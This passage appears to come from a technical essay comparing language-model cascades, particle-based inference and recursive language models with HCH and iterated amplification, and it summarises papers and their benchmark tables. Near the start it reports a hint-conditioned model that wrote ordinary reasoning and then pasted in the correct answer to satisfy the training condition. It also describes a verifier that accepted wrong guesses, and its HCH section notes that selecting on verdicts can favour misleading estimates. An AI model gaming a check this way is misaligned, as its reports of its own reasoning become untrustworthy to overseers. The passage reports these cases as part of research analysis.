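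TRICE clearly beat STaR on both. STaR never found a valid thought for about a fifth of the GSM8K training questions, compared with about 1% for TRICE. But the paper's closing claim that TRICE outperforms rejection sampling holds only for the first column. On GSM8K, rejection sampling, which draws several thoughts and trains on the successful ones, gave the better result but took longer to reach it.

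Phan and colleagues also tried an alternative in which a second model saw the right answer and was trained to write thoughts that led to it. The model learned to write ordinary reasoning, mistakes included, and then paste in the right answer at the end. In the tram example, it might write "12 times 2 is 24, so the answer is 22". Up to the final answer, its text was nearly indistinguishable from that of a model without the hint. The condition required only that the text end with the right answer, and pasting was the easiest way to meet it. Phan and colleagues did not formally evaluate the quality of the reasoning in TRICE, but they say that it also sometimes reached right answers for the wrong reasons.

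### The twenty questions experiment

The only experiment in the 2022 cascades paper had Google's language model LaMDA 137B play both sides of twenty questions. Alice knows a concept and answers yes or no, and Bob tries to guess it. The model played 50 conversations for each of 40 concepts, which ranged from "apple" to "perspicacious", and Bob had only ten questions instead of the usual twenty. The program started each of Bob's turns with the words "Is the concept", rejected a conversation if Bob's reply was not a question, and blanked out the concept if Alice gave it away.

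The main text reports that the model solved 29% of the tasks, but the appendix lists 11 of 40 concepts as solved, which is 27.5%. The paper does not explain the difference or specify how many of the 50 conversations had to succeed for a concept to count as solved. The appendix calls the 11 the least abstract concepts. Most are everyday things such as shoes and cows, but the list also includes "love" and "beauty".

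The printed conversations show how rough the method was. When the concept was "television", Bob asked twice whether it came from the Monopoly board and never got close. When it was "love", Bob asked whether it was "an abstract concept such as love or happiness", and the program recorded a success because the question contained the word "love". This looks like a small case of a faulty verifier, since the test was supposed to detect a correct guess but accepted any question that mentioned the word.

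Dohan and colleagues describe a more ambitious goal of conditioning on Alice saying "yes" as early as possible and inferring what Bob should ask. That would make good questions more likely from the first turn. The experiment only sampled conversations forward and sorted them into successes and failures. If all 50 conversations about a concept fail, this approach yields no successful examples. They say they did not evaluate any inference method beyond rejection sampling, and they call efficient inference the core technical challenge. They hoped that particle methods, which statisticians had already applied to other probabilistic programs, would help.

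### Selecting before the end

The first published attempt to do this for programs with language models came a year later, in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023). The paper, which shares some authors with the 2020 shopping program, cites the cascades paper and gives an inference method for programs of this general kind.

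One of their examples shows why enforcing a rule one step at a time isn't enough. The model has to continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. A simple program blocks each piece of text that would immediately break the rule. The model then starts "mortgage", gets as far as "mortg", and cannot finish the word. Conditioning on the whole text obeying the rule would have made the model less likely to start that word, because few acceptable texts continue from there.

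Sequential Monte Carlo approximates this kind of conditioning by developing many runs side by side and selecting among them along the way. Each unfinished run is called a particle. A basic version works as follows:

1. **Extend.** The model adds one step to each particle. A step may be a single word or a whole line of reasoning.
2. **Weigh.** A scoring rule gives each particle a weight, such as the probability that a verifier passes its latest step.
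3. **Resample.** The program draws a new set of the same size from the old one, with each particle's chance proportional to its weight. It can draw the same particle several times. Particles with high weights are copied and those with low weights tend to disappear, after which all weights are equal again.
4. **Repeat** until every particle has finished, then choose one at random.

With ten particles in the tram example, about six would multiply the stops and four would count the gaps. Each of the six has a weight of 0.2 and each of the four has a weight of 0.8, for a total of 4.4. After resampling, an average of about 2.7 of the ten would be copies of the thought that multiplies the stops, and 7.3 would be copies of the one that counts the gaps. Each particle then writes its own answer, and about 7.9 of the ten would be right. This is the same 79% as with rejection sampling, but all ten runs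 reach an answer. In a chain of five such steps, rejection sampling would discard 60 of every 61 runs, while the particle method would have ten particles at every stage.

The method helps less than this suggests, because copies share their past. Ten particles descended from one early thought provide ten samples of the ending but only one of the beginning. Programs therefore often resample only when the weights become very uneven. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) describes the usual measure of this, the effective sample size, which is one divided by the sum of the squares of the normalized weights. In the tram example it is 6.9, so the ten weighted particles are equivalent to about seven independent ones. The same paper adds random revisions after resampling to restore variety. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) addresses the related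 problem of committing too early when the scores are overconfident.

The choice of weights matters most. Ideally, the score of an unfinished text would be its expected final score over all the ways the model might continue it. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that nobody can generally compute this, so designers write an approximation by hand or train one. The method also has uses unrelated to correctness. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses it to generate text more quickly, with one model proposing the text and a second supplying the weights.

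### Results with particles

*Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to mathematics problems, using scores from a process reward model, a verifier trained to judge unfinished solutions. It compared several ways of using 64 samples per problem. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Llama-3.2-1B got 26.8% right with a single attempt, 46.6% with best-of-N and 59.6% with particles. The corresponding figures for a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, were 79.6%, 83.0% and 87.0%.

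The gain over best-of-N is convincing, since both methods used the same reward model. The gain over a single attempt is harder to interpret because the reward model has 7 billion parameters, about seven times as many as the Llama model whose outputs it scored. Much of that improvement may come from the larger model's knowledge.

Puri and colleagues argue that resampling particles also works better than search when the reward model is faulty. Search methods treat the scores as exact and keep only the best candidates, whereas resampling gives lower-scoring candidates some chance of surviving. The table with the invented timetable fits this argument, since conditioning did much less damage there than taking the best of 400. The algorithm printed in their paper favors high scores less strongly than the formula for conditioning does. It resamples in proportion to e raised to the score, so scores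 of 0.8 and 0.2 would give odds of about 1.8 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.

It's less clear that accurate conditioning is what makes these methods work. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, define the target as the model's own distribution conditioned on a correct answer, and ask how close a particle method gets to it. They prove that the error is at most

√(H² C (D + 1) / N)

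where H is the number of steps, N the number of particles, C a limit on how much one step can raise the chance of success, and D a measure of how far the imperfect scores distort the target. Doubling the length of the reasoning thus requires four times as many particles for the same guarantee. They also prove that if the scores are even moderately inaccurate, no method that selects without looking ahead can work with a fixed number of particles as texts get longer. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) takes a different route and sometimes erases text that the model has already written, so that early errors do less harm.

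In controlled tests, where the researchers could compute the target, better scores brought the output closer to it. On MATH500, particles were at least as accurate as best-of-N on the vast majority of problems. But when Golowich and colleagues varied the sharpness of the scores on ten of these problems, greater distortion of the target often came with more right answers. They suspect that sharper scores are better at removing wrong partial solutions, even though they also remove some right ones. If so, part of the benefit comes from favoring high-scoring solutions more strongly than conditioning would, which is fine as long as the verifier is good. Their comparison with best-of-N also favored high scores more strongly, because it took the highest-scoring particle at the end instead of choosing one at random.

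*Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes DisCIPL, a system in which a language model writes the inference program. A planner model (GPT-4o) reads the task and writes code that specifies how to extend, score and check candidate texts. A much smaller follower model (Llama-3.2-1B) then generates the text under the control of that code. One set of tasks required sentences to follow strict rules, such as having certain words in certain positions.

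| Method | Sentences that met the rules | Coherence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Follower alone | 4% | 9.0 |
| GPT-4o alone | 24% | 9.1 |
| DisCIPL with rejection sampling | 11% | 8.6 |
| DisCIPL with sequential Monte Carlo | 81% | 5.7 |
| DisCIPL with importance sampling | 87% | 5.3 |
| o1, a reasoning model | 95% | 7.7 |

Rejection sampling did badly because, as expected, the follower rarely produced a valid sentence. In the two more successful versions, the planner's code guided the sentence word by word. The verifier was unusually reliable here, since ordinary code can check a word's position, and the checks that the planner wrote agreed closely with the correct ones. But testing the rules strictly made the sentences much less coherent than those the follower wrote freely, according to a separate model that graded the writing. Sequential Monte Carlo lost slightly less coherence than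 importance sampling, because resampling removed some sentences that obeyed the rules but read badly.

### Why HCH has no verdict to fix

HCH only runs forward. A copy of Hugh asked to estimate a transit system's maintenance costs gives whatever estimate Hugh would give with the same help, and nothing that happens higher up the tree can change how likely that estimate was.

Suppose the copies' answers vary from run to run, and someone keeps only the runs in which Hugh, at the top, says he is confident in his choice of design. Maintenance estimates that leave Hugh confident would be more common in those runs than in ordinary ones. Such estimates might be well researched, but they might also be round numbers that raise no awkward questions. This could happen without any copy intending it. If Hugh were confident in one run out of a hundred, a misleading estimate could be up to a hundred times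 as common in the kept runs as in HCH.

Christiano wanted HCH to specify what a person would conclude after enough thought, but a conditioned tree specifies what the person would conclude in the cases where a verdict is favorable. If the verdict is accurate, the conditioned answer may be more useful, and the results on mathematics problems support that. But nobody has a comparably reliable way to judge whether a city has accepted the right level of risk.

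The same difference appears in training. In the imitation-based version of iterated amplification, the model learns from all the answers that the human and the assisting copies produce. In each round of STaR, the model also learns by imitation, but only from the thoughts that led to a known answer.

Hugh can still select among answers himself. He could ask for a cost estimate, have another copy check it, and ask again until one passes. This is rejection sampling written as a forward program, and the definition of HCH allows it. If his copies always respond identically to identical questions, he would have to reword the request each time. HCH would then also favor whatever the checker accepts, but Hugh would have chosen the test, and he could use the number of failed attempts as a reason to distrust the estimate that finally passed.

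## HCH written as a program, and who chooses the sub-questions

HCH has no verdict to condition on, so a program that only runs forward can express it. The program below uses the notation of Dohan and colleagues but is not one of theirs. It takes a question, lets the answerer pose sub-questions, calls itself on each one, and returns an answer.

```python
def hch(question):
    notes = []                         # sub-questions and replies so far
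    while True:
        step = yield S('step', question=question, notes=notes)
        if step.startswith('ANSWER: '):
            return step.removeprefix('ANSWER: ')
        reply = yield from hch(step)   # a new copy takes the sub-question
        notes.append((step, reply))
```

Each pass through the loop makes one model call, which returns either a sub-question or the word "ANSWER" followed by a final answer. If it returns a sub-question, the function calls itself on that sub-question, with a new empty list of notes. The result is added to the outer call's notes, and the loop continues until the model returns a final answer. "yield from" passes the inner call's requests for strings to the same controller that handles the outer call's requests. A full version would also give every string its own name.

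If the model split the transit question the way Hugh did, the tree would again have seven nodes. The run would make 13 model calls, because each node needs one call for each sub-question it asks and one for its answer. In general, a tree with N nodes takes 2N − 1 calls.

The program becomes HCH if Hugh takes the model's place, reading the question and the notes and typing the next line. In the equation M(Q) = H(Q, M), the loop corresponds to H, and the function's calls to itself correspond to M. If the program instead uses a predictor of what Hugh would type, it becomes a step-by-step version of HCH^P.

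The translation does lose Hugh's memory. While he waits for an estimate of maintenance costs, Hugh remembers why he wanted it, whereas the next model call sees only the question and the notes. Ought ran into the same problem when it considered using real workers, and listed three ways to handle the wait:

- Stop the worker's clock, which in effect gives the worker extra time to think.
- Let a new worker take over after each sub-question, using the notes that the last one left.
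- Have the worker write a simple program that combines the replies when they arrive.

Ought preferred the relay of workers, which is also how the loop above uses model calls.

### From one worker to a tree of workers

Ought's taxonomy builds up to HCH from two simpler schemes. In its notation, x is a task, H is a worker with 15 minutes, and f(x, n) is a procedure that solves x with at most n calls to workers.

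| Scheme | Formula | Closest published cascade |
|---|---|---|
| One call | f(x, n) = H(x) | A single question and answer |
| Iteration (here with n = 3) | f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init"))) | Selection-inference |
| Recursion | f(x, n) = H(x, H_{limit n}) | None |

The calls in the iteration formula run from the inside out. The first worker gets the task, an empty draft ("init") and the number of calls remaining, which is two. The second worker gets the task and the first one's partial answer, and the third completes the answer. A long enough chain could do a lot of work, but each worker has to read the previous worker's notes within 15 minutes. On the transit question, the last worker would have to learn about ridership, construction, upkeep and risk from one set of notes.

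Recursion removes this bottleneck because a worker can hand parts of the task to other workers, who can do the same. The limit n applies to the whole tree of workers, and Ought would divide it by giving each sub-question its own budget. HCH is the limiting case in which n is unbounded.

Selection-inference counts as iteration because it carries a growing list of deductions from round to round, much as Ought's workers pass on their notes.

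### Who decides how to split a question

The parts of HCH correspond closely to parts of the recursive program, and less closely to parts of selection-inference:

| HCH | Recursive program | Selection-inference |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh or one of his copies | One run of the function | No equivalent, since each call has a fixed job |
| A question to a copy | The string passed to the function | No equivalent |
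| The copy's reply | The string the function returns | A deduction added to the list |
| The whole tree of questions and answers | The trace | The trace |
| Hugh decides whether to split a question | The model decides | The programmer decided beforehand |
| Hugh chooses the sub-questions | The model chooses them | The programmer chose the steps, and the model chooses the facts |
| Hugh decides when he knows enough | The model writes "ANSWER" | The model says "yes" to stopping, or the fifth round ends |

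The first important difference between HCH and the published cascades is how they split a question (see the rows about splitting). In selection-inference, an inference call follows every selection call, whatever the question is about. In HCH, Hugh decides whether to ask a third question, and what it will be, after he has seen the first two replies. Each copy of Hugh can do the same with its own question.

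This difference also appears in the probabilities. Suppose each node writes all its sub-questions at once. Let s be the probability that the model writes a particular list of sub-questions q_1, …, q_k, and r the probability that it gives answer A after seeing the replies a_1, …, a_k. The distribution of answers then satisfies

P(A | Q) = Σ s(q_1…q_k | Q) × [∏_i P(a_i | q_i)] × r(A | Q, q_1, a_1, …, q_k, a_k)

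where the sum runs over all possible lists of sub-questions and replies. An empty list means that the node answers directly. The formula resembles the earlier sum over thoughts, except that P appears on both sides, just as M does in M(Q) = H(Q, M). If the model always responded in the same way to the same prompt, every probability would be 0 or 1 and the formula would reduce to the equation for HCH.

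Suppose the model is given the question about the tram line with 12 stops. Half the time it answers directly, and is then right with probability 0.66. The other half of the time, it splits the question into two sub-questions, how many gaps there are and how long each one takes. If it answers these correctly with probabilities 0.9 and 0.95, and both answers must be right, this route succeeds with probability 0.855. Across both routes, the program is right about 76% of the time. The decision to split is a random string, and its probability affects the result in the same way as that of any other random string in the program.

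HCH gives one answer to each question, while a program that samples may answer the same question differently in two parts of the tree. This mismatch is easy to fix by storing the first answer and reusing it. Ought suggests a similar cache to avoid repeated work.

The definition of a cascade allows a model to choose its own sub-questions, since a sampled string can be the input to a recursive call. In the methods that Dohan and colleagues described, however, a researcher had already chosen the steps.

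At the end of their discussion, they propose using program induction (automatic search for a program that does a given job) to find cascades for a task, "rather than assuming a fixed probabilistic program structure". The programmer would then no longer choose the sub-questions, but this change alone would not let the nodes choose them. The search could produce one sequence of steps for all transit questions, whereas Hugh can split each transit question differently.

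Program induction has advanced since then, but mostly for ordinary programs. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, consider a user who knows how a column of names should look but cannot write the code to reformat it. A language model writes many candidate programs that fit a few examples. The algorithm then picks the input that should best tell the candidates apart, asks the user for the correct output, and drops the programs that get it wrong. It stops when one group of programs that behave alike holds more than half of the probability. On CodeARC, a test of this task, the method was up to 22 percentage points more accurate than a language-model agent.

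Their method assumes that programs are deterministic, so it eliminates a candidate after one wrong output. A cascade that is right 76% of the time would fail that test on many inputs. Searching for cascades would need a score that tolerates some wrong outputs, and many more runs. Other researchers have taken a more direct approach and let a model decide how to split a task as it works.

### A recipe for amplification

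Ought published *Factored Cognition Primer* (Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing, 2022), a tutorial on programs of this kind, with a Python library for running them. The tutorial builds up to recursive question answering in four stages. A model first writes sub-questions, then answers them, then uses the answers to help with the original question, and finally breaks the sub-questions into sub-questions of their own. The tutorial cites the 2018 paper on iterated amplification, so it is connected to HCH much more directly than the cascades paper is.

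The main part of the program, from Ought's *Recursive amplification*, is short. In simplified form, with new names for its parts, it works like this:

```python
def amplify(question, depth=1):
    notes = []
    if depth > 0:                              # at depth 0, skip this part
        for sub in write_subquestions(question):     # one model call
            # the original handles all the sub-questions in parallel
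            notes.append((sub, amplify(sub, depth - 1)))
    return answer_using(notes, question)             # one model call
```

At depth 0 the model answers the question directly. At depth 1 the program first gets answers to one layer of sub-questions and adds those answers to the prompt as background information. At depth 2 each of those sub-questions has its own layer of sub-questions. With five sub-questions per node, the recipe makes 7 model calls at depth 1, 37 at depth 2 and 187 at depth 3.

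The model chooses the sub-questions, but the program splits every question until it reaches the chosen depth, however simple the question is. In an example from Ought's *Asking subquestions*, the original question is how creatine affects cognition, and the prompt calls for two to five self-contained sub-questions. The model's sub-questions are what creatine is, what cognition is, how creatine affects cognition, and what benefits and side effects it has. The third repeats the original question. At depth 2, the recipe would split it again, and would also split "What is cognition?", which is simple enough to hardly need splitting.

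Hugh would probably have noticed that he was asking his copy the question he had just received. The tutorial covers this kind of judgment only in its exercises. In one, readers let the model decide whether to answer or ask another sub-question, and see how deep the tree gets without a limit. In another, they write a version in which earlier replies can influence later sub-questions. A program with both changes would be very close to the eight-line function above. Ought's *Amplification Revisited* goes further, suggesting that readers let the model choose at each point from all the kinds of step in the tutorial.

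### Splitting only when the model is unsure

*The Art of SOCRATIC QUESTIONING* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses the model's stated confidence to determine whether to split a question into sub-questions. The method uses ChatGPT for every step. The model answers a question and rates its confidence as high, medium or low. If the rating is high, the program accepts the answer. Otherwise, another call writes sub-questions, and the whole method runs on each of them. The program turns the results into short statements, called hints, and the model tries the original question again. Limits on the depth and the number of attempts ensure that the process ends.

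One test question was why a heavy rock in free fall accelerates no faster than a light one. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, ChatGPT wrongly answered that gravity exerts the same force on both. With Socratic Questioning, it first collected hints, including the formula for gravitational force and the fact that mass does not affect acceleration in free fall. It then correctly answered that the ratio of force to mass is the same for both rocks.

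Across tests of mathematics, physics, chemistry and logic, the method averaged 50.7% with up to three attempts per question, a moderate gain over chain-of-thought prompting (45.1%) and self-consistency (46.0%). However, Qi and colleagues report that ChatGPT rarely generated sub-questions because it was overconfident. A node that can decide not to split a question must be able to detect when its own answer is unreliable, and HCH depends on Hugh having the same ability.

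On the mathematics problems, accuracy rose when the model could make more attempts at each question, but fell when the program allowed deeper trees of sub-questions. Qi and colleagues suggest that the problems may not have been hard enough to need the extra depth, or that deeper sub-questions brought in irrelevant information. The first explanation is hard to accept because the method solved only about 12% of these problems, so the second seems more likely.

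### Recursive Language Models

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let the model write the program that splits the task. They wanted models to handle inputs far longer than a single call can read. Their system, which they call an RLM, works as follows:

1. It stores the input as a variable in a Python session. The model at the top, called the root, sees only a brief description of it, such as its length and its first few words.
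2. The root writes code that can search the input, cut it into pieces, and send any piece to another model call with a question.
3. The session runs the code. Full results stay in variables, and the root sees a shortened version of whatever the code prints.
4. The root writes more code based on what it has seen. This continues until it marks a piece of text, or the contents of a variable, as the final answer.

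If the input were 5,000 letters from residents about two transit designs, for example, the root might write this:

```python
votes = {'A': 0, 'B': 0}
for letter in letters:
    side = llm_query('Which design does this letter favor? '
                     'Reply with A or B only.\n' + letter)
    votes[side] += 1
```

The root has written one question, and the loop sends it 5,000 times. Hugh could not type that many questions in a day. He would have to give half of the letters to each of two copies, who would divide them again in the same way for several levels. In most earlier systems in which a model could delegate, it also had to write out each request separately, which limited how much it could delegate. Zhang and colleagues regard making calls from inside a loop as perhaps the most important feature of their design. This feature resembles Ought's idea of having workers write a program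 to combine the replies, except that the root can look at the results and then write another program.

In one run, GPT-5 had to find the winner of a beauty pageant at a town festival named after a vegetable stew. The input was 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens, about 30 times what GPT-5 can read at once. The root model began by searching for terms such as "festival" and "beauty pageant", and for the names of some likely stews. This turned up a promising article. The root used one model call to read the article and name the winner, used two more to check the details, and then gave the right name. The run cost eight cents. The instructions had suggested ways to split long texts, but the model devised the plan for this question itself.

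### How well the self-written programs worked

The main experiments used four tasks, chosen so that the amount of work grows with the length of the input at different rates.

| Task | What it requires | Length of input in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | Answer a multiple-choice question about a large collection of code | 23,000 to 4.2 million |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Combine facts from several of 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million |
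| OOLONG | Sort nearly every entry in a long list into categories, then compare totals | 131,000 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | List all pairs of users whose entries meet certain conditions | 32,000 |

Zhang and colleagues compared RLMs with several existing methods. CodeAct is an agent that writes and runs code but has the whole input in its prompt. A compaction agent summarizes what it has read whenever its prompt fills up. OpenCode and Claude Code are coding agents, which they tested both with the input in the prompt and with it in a file. Claude Code ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Everything else in this table ran on GPT-5, although the RLMs and the compaction agent used smaller versions of GPT-5 for some of the work. The scores are percentages.

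| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| CodeAct with keyword search | 22.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| CodeAct with sub-calls | 24.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 28.4 |
| Compaction agent | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, input in prompt | 18.0 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 3.1 |
| OpenCode, input in file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Claude Code, input in prompt | 12.0 | 0.0 | 40.2 | 0.1 |
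| Claude Code, input in file | 62.0 | 84.0 | 48.0 | 6.5 |
| RLM without sub-calls (depth 0) | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM, depth 1 (the default) | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| RLM, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| RLM, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The default RLM beat GPT-5 alone by 38, 91, 12 and 58 percentage points on the four tasks, and the compaction agent by 4, 21, 10 and 58 points. The abstract gives the median relative improvement as 26% over compaction, 130% over CodeAct with sub-calls and 13% over Claude Code. The abstract omits OpenCode with the input in a file, which did slightly better than the default RLM on two of the four tasks. The median improvement over OpenCode, calculated the same way, is only about 2%. The default RLM has a clear advantage on OOLONG-Pairs, where no other method reached 30%.

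These totals combine the benefits of splitting and of keeping the input out of the prompt. Comparing the default with the version without sub-calls separates the two. On CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, the version without sub-calls came within four points of the default, so most of the gain there came from storing the text in a variable. Sub-calls added 20 points on OOLONG and 14 on OOLONG-Pairs. Both tasks require judging the meaning of almost every entry, which keyword searches can't do. This is good evidence that a model can choose useful sub-questions, at least when the task divides naturally into many similar pieces.

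A second model, Qwen3-Coder, gained less from making its own sub-calls. They raised its scores on the two OOLONG tasks by about five points each but lowered its score on CodeQA from 66% to 56%. For a simple task where GPT-5 would make about ten sub-calls, Qwen3-Coder could make hundreds or thousands, even though its instructions included an extra warning about the cost. In one run on OOLONG-Pairs, it had the correct list of pairs stored in a variable, redid the work five times, and then returned a different, incorrect list.

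Ought had warned about this kind of failure in human workers. A worker who divides a task badly can spoil the whole answer, even if everyone else in the tree does good work. Ought's suggested remedy was to keep every worker's notes open, so that later workers could revise the sub-questions and pass the changes up the tree. An RLM has some of this flexibility, since the root can abandon a bad plan after seeing its results. Zhang and colleagues found that RLMs often recovered from a poor first plan, but that the first plan still mattered for the final score. (DisCIPL, the self-steering system, writes its program in one go and, according to them, cannot recover from mistakes in it.)

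### Models split better with advice

The experiment that bears most directly on who should choose the sub-questions used LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems whose steps depend on one another. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 alone, as an RLM that had to work out how to split the problems itself, and as an RLM given written hints on how to split them.

| Method | Overall | Mathematics | Computer science | Chemistry | Logic | Chess |
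|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 40.4 | 37.0 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| RLM | 50.6 | 5.6 | 11.0 | 50.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| RLM with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 46.0 | 52.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Without hints, the RLM did far better than the plain model at chess and logic, and far worse at mathematics and computer science. The hints told the root to use a sub-call to list all the steps and their dependencies, to solve the steps in order using further sub-calls, and to check each result before using it. They also told it not to do any mathematics itself. With the hints, the RLM beat the plain model in every subject.

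The hints described a general method without giving any sub-questions, and the model applied that method to each problem. The system therefore falls between a cascade with fixed steps and HCH, because a person chose the method of splitting and the model chose the splits. The results suggest that this division of labor worked better than leaving everything to the model. But these problems already consisted of linked steps, so splitting them mostly required careful reading. Finding the right sub-questions for a transit plan would be harder.

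Training can also teach models to split tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 1,000 runs in which Qwen3-Coder had acted as an RLM, excluding runs that scored zero. Its scores on the four main tasks improved by a median of 28%, even though the training tasks were unrelated to them. They trained it only to act as the root, reasoning that answering a sub-question is much like answering any other question.

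### How deep the recursion goes

Despite the name, an RLM at its default setting has only one layer of sub-calls, so a sub-call cannot make further sub-calls. In the transit example, Hugh could still ask about cost, but the copy who took that question would have to answer it alone.

At higher settings, the root can call one function to make a plain model call or another to start a complete RLM with its own Python session. The instructions recommend a complete RLM for sub-tasks that need several steps. So the parent decides whether a child can split its question, and a child that can do so then decides whether to. In HCH, every copy can split its question.

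GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs rose from 58% at depth 1 to 76% at depth 3. Extra depth made little difference on BrowseComp-Plus and OOLONG, and its CodeQA score rose and then fell. For Qwen3-Coder, depths 2 and 3 improved the BrowseComp-Plus score by more than 20 points but lowered its scores on the other three benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to coding errors, which Qwen3-Coder made often and which spread when the sub-calls also had to write code.

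In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) repeated part of the work with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. On OOLONG, DeepSeek scored 0% alone, 42.1% at depth 1 and 33.7% at depth 2. Kimi scored 86.6%, 60.0% and 55.0%. On a simple search for a phrase hidden in a long text, both models scored perfectly without recursion and worse with it. DeepSeek's average time on that search rose from 3.6 seconds alone to 344.5 seconds at depth 2. In one failure at depth 2, DeepSeek was asked to find "magic numbers" hidden in the text but instead listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which it had learned in training.

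Wang concludes that deeper recursion makes models overthink. The evidence is thin, because each condition had only 20 questions and one run. The drops from depth 1 to depth 2 on OOLONG amount to about two questions for DeepSeek and one for Kimi. DeepSeek's score of 0% is also misleading, since Wang explains in an appendix that in an early run the model found the right answers but did not put them in the required format. However, the slowdown is much too large to be chance, and Kimi's drop from 86.6% to 60.0% suggests that splitting can hurt a model that already handles the whole input well.

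A later paper, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), studies a design closer to the eight-line program. The model can work on a subproblem in a separate context and return only the answer. Within that context, it can answer directly or open another one, so every node makes this choice, as in HCH.

### Agents that create other agents

By 2026, commercial software commonly let models delegate work. In Claude Code, the main agent can pass a task to a subagent. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the subagent works in its own context and returns only a summary. Users can define subagents for particular jobs, such as reviewing code for security problems, and give each one its own instructions and tools. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* explains that Claude then delegates to a subagent whenever a task matches the subagent's description.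 A person writes that description, as in a cascade, but the model chooses when to use the subagent and what to ask it to do.

Claude Code's subagents could not originally create subagents of their own. A guide by Kno2gether reports that on June 9, 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, announced a version that allows up to five levels. OpenClaw, another agent system, also limits the number of levels, but the user can change the limit. According to its documentation, an agent above the lowest permitted level can create others and check on their progress, with at most five active at a time by default. An agent at the lowest level lacks the tools to create others, so it must do its task alone.

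## One model at every node: shared weights against copies of one human

A cascade usually has the same model at every node, just as HCH has the same person at every node. In the framework of Dohan and colleagues, one pretrained model supplies the probabilities for every variable in the program. The call that selects facts and the call that writes the final answer therefore use the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds to any prompt. Programmers can also mix models, for instance by adding a separately trained verifier.

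Using one model at every node, as HCH uses copies of one human, is probably the closest likeness between the two constructions. But two calls to one model can differ in ways that two copies of Hugh cannot, and many nodes can make the same mistake because they share a model.

### What each node imitates

In HCH^P, the predictor learns from records of one person, Hugh, answering questions with the machine's help. A pretrained language model has instead learned to continue documents written by a very large number of people. If a prompt contains a question about the cost of maintaining a tram line, plausible continuations include an engineer's estimate, a manufacturer's brochure and an angry letter to a newspaper. The rest of the prompt determines which is most likely. In the twenty questions experiment, for example, the prompt alone determined whether the model played Alice or Bob.

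The same weights can produce different judgments at different nodes because the prompts differ. If the prompt about risk reads like a safety audit and the prompt about cost reads like a budget speech, the replies may reflect different views of how much a city should spend to prevent an accident. In HCH, Hugh would apply his own view at both nodes. A programmer can make the replies more consistent by putting the same description of the answerer into every prompt, but a few paragraphs can't specify how Hugh would weigh every case.

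Pretraining also gives a model little practice in Hugh's situation, because almost nobody has written down what they asked copies of themselves and what they concluded from the replies. This may partly explain why models sometimes write weak sub-questions, such as the one in Ought's tutorial that repeated the original question.

Most current models have also gone through instruction tuning, in which developers further train a pretrained model on requests paired with good responses. They usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of the model's responses. After this training, the model reliably answers a request instead of continuing it as a document, and it needs fewer worked examples. But the ratings come from many people judging finished responses, so the model learns to write what raters tend to prefer, which differs from what any one rater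 would conclude with HCH's help.

This training may also make a model's answers less varied. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, suggests that the training can concentrate probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, although Ding's data do not identify the cause. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, cite earlier research in which a model's code varied less than the code in its training data. Changing the sampling settings did not fix this, and the problem was worse in models trained with RLHF.

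An accurate predictor of Hugh would also reproduce his ignorance. If Hugh doesn't know what a kilometer of tram track costs, HCH^P should predict that he asks for help or guesses. An instruction-tuned model that has learned the figure gives it. The nodes of a cascade may therefore have more information than Hugh, but there is less reason to treat their answers as his.

### Frozen weights and trained stages

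A cascade normally leaves the model unchanged. If a tree of model calls works out which transit design is better and someone asks the same question the next day, the model must repeat the work unless the program stored the answer. Iterated amplification trains the model on the tree's answers, so the next tree has a stronger model at every node.

Rafael Harth's comment on Christiano's post numbers the stages of this process. Read literally, it defines each stage as a prediction of the previous stage's output, in which case a perfect predictor would never improve on stage zero. Harth presumably meant a prediction of the human consulting the previous stage, as in Christiano's definition. In the notation used for HCH,

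HCH^P_0(Q) = P's prediction of Hugh's answer to Q without help

HCH^P_n(Q) = P's prediction of H(Q, HCH^P_{n−1}) for n ≥ 1

If P learned perfectly, the transit example would take three rounds of training:

| Stage | What P learns to predict | A question it can now answer in one call |
|---|---|---|
| HCH^P_0 | Hugh working alone | What would construction cost? |
| HCH^P_1 | Hugh consulting HCH^P_0 | Which design costs more in total? |
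| HCH^P_2 | Hugh consulting HCH^P_1 | Which design is better? |

One call to HCH^P_2 would then replace the seven-node tree, which took 13 calls in the recursive program. Developers could also put HCH^P_2 at the bottom of a new tree. If Hugh consults copies who each consult HCH^P_2, his answer draws on four levels of help, although the new tree has only two levels below him.

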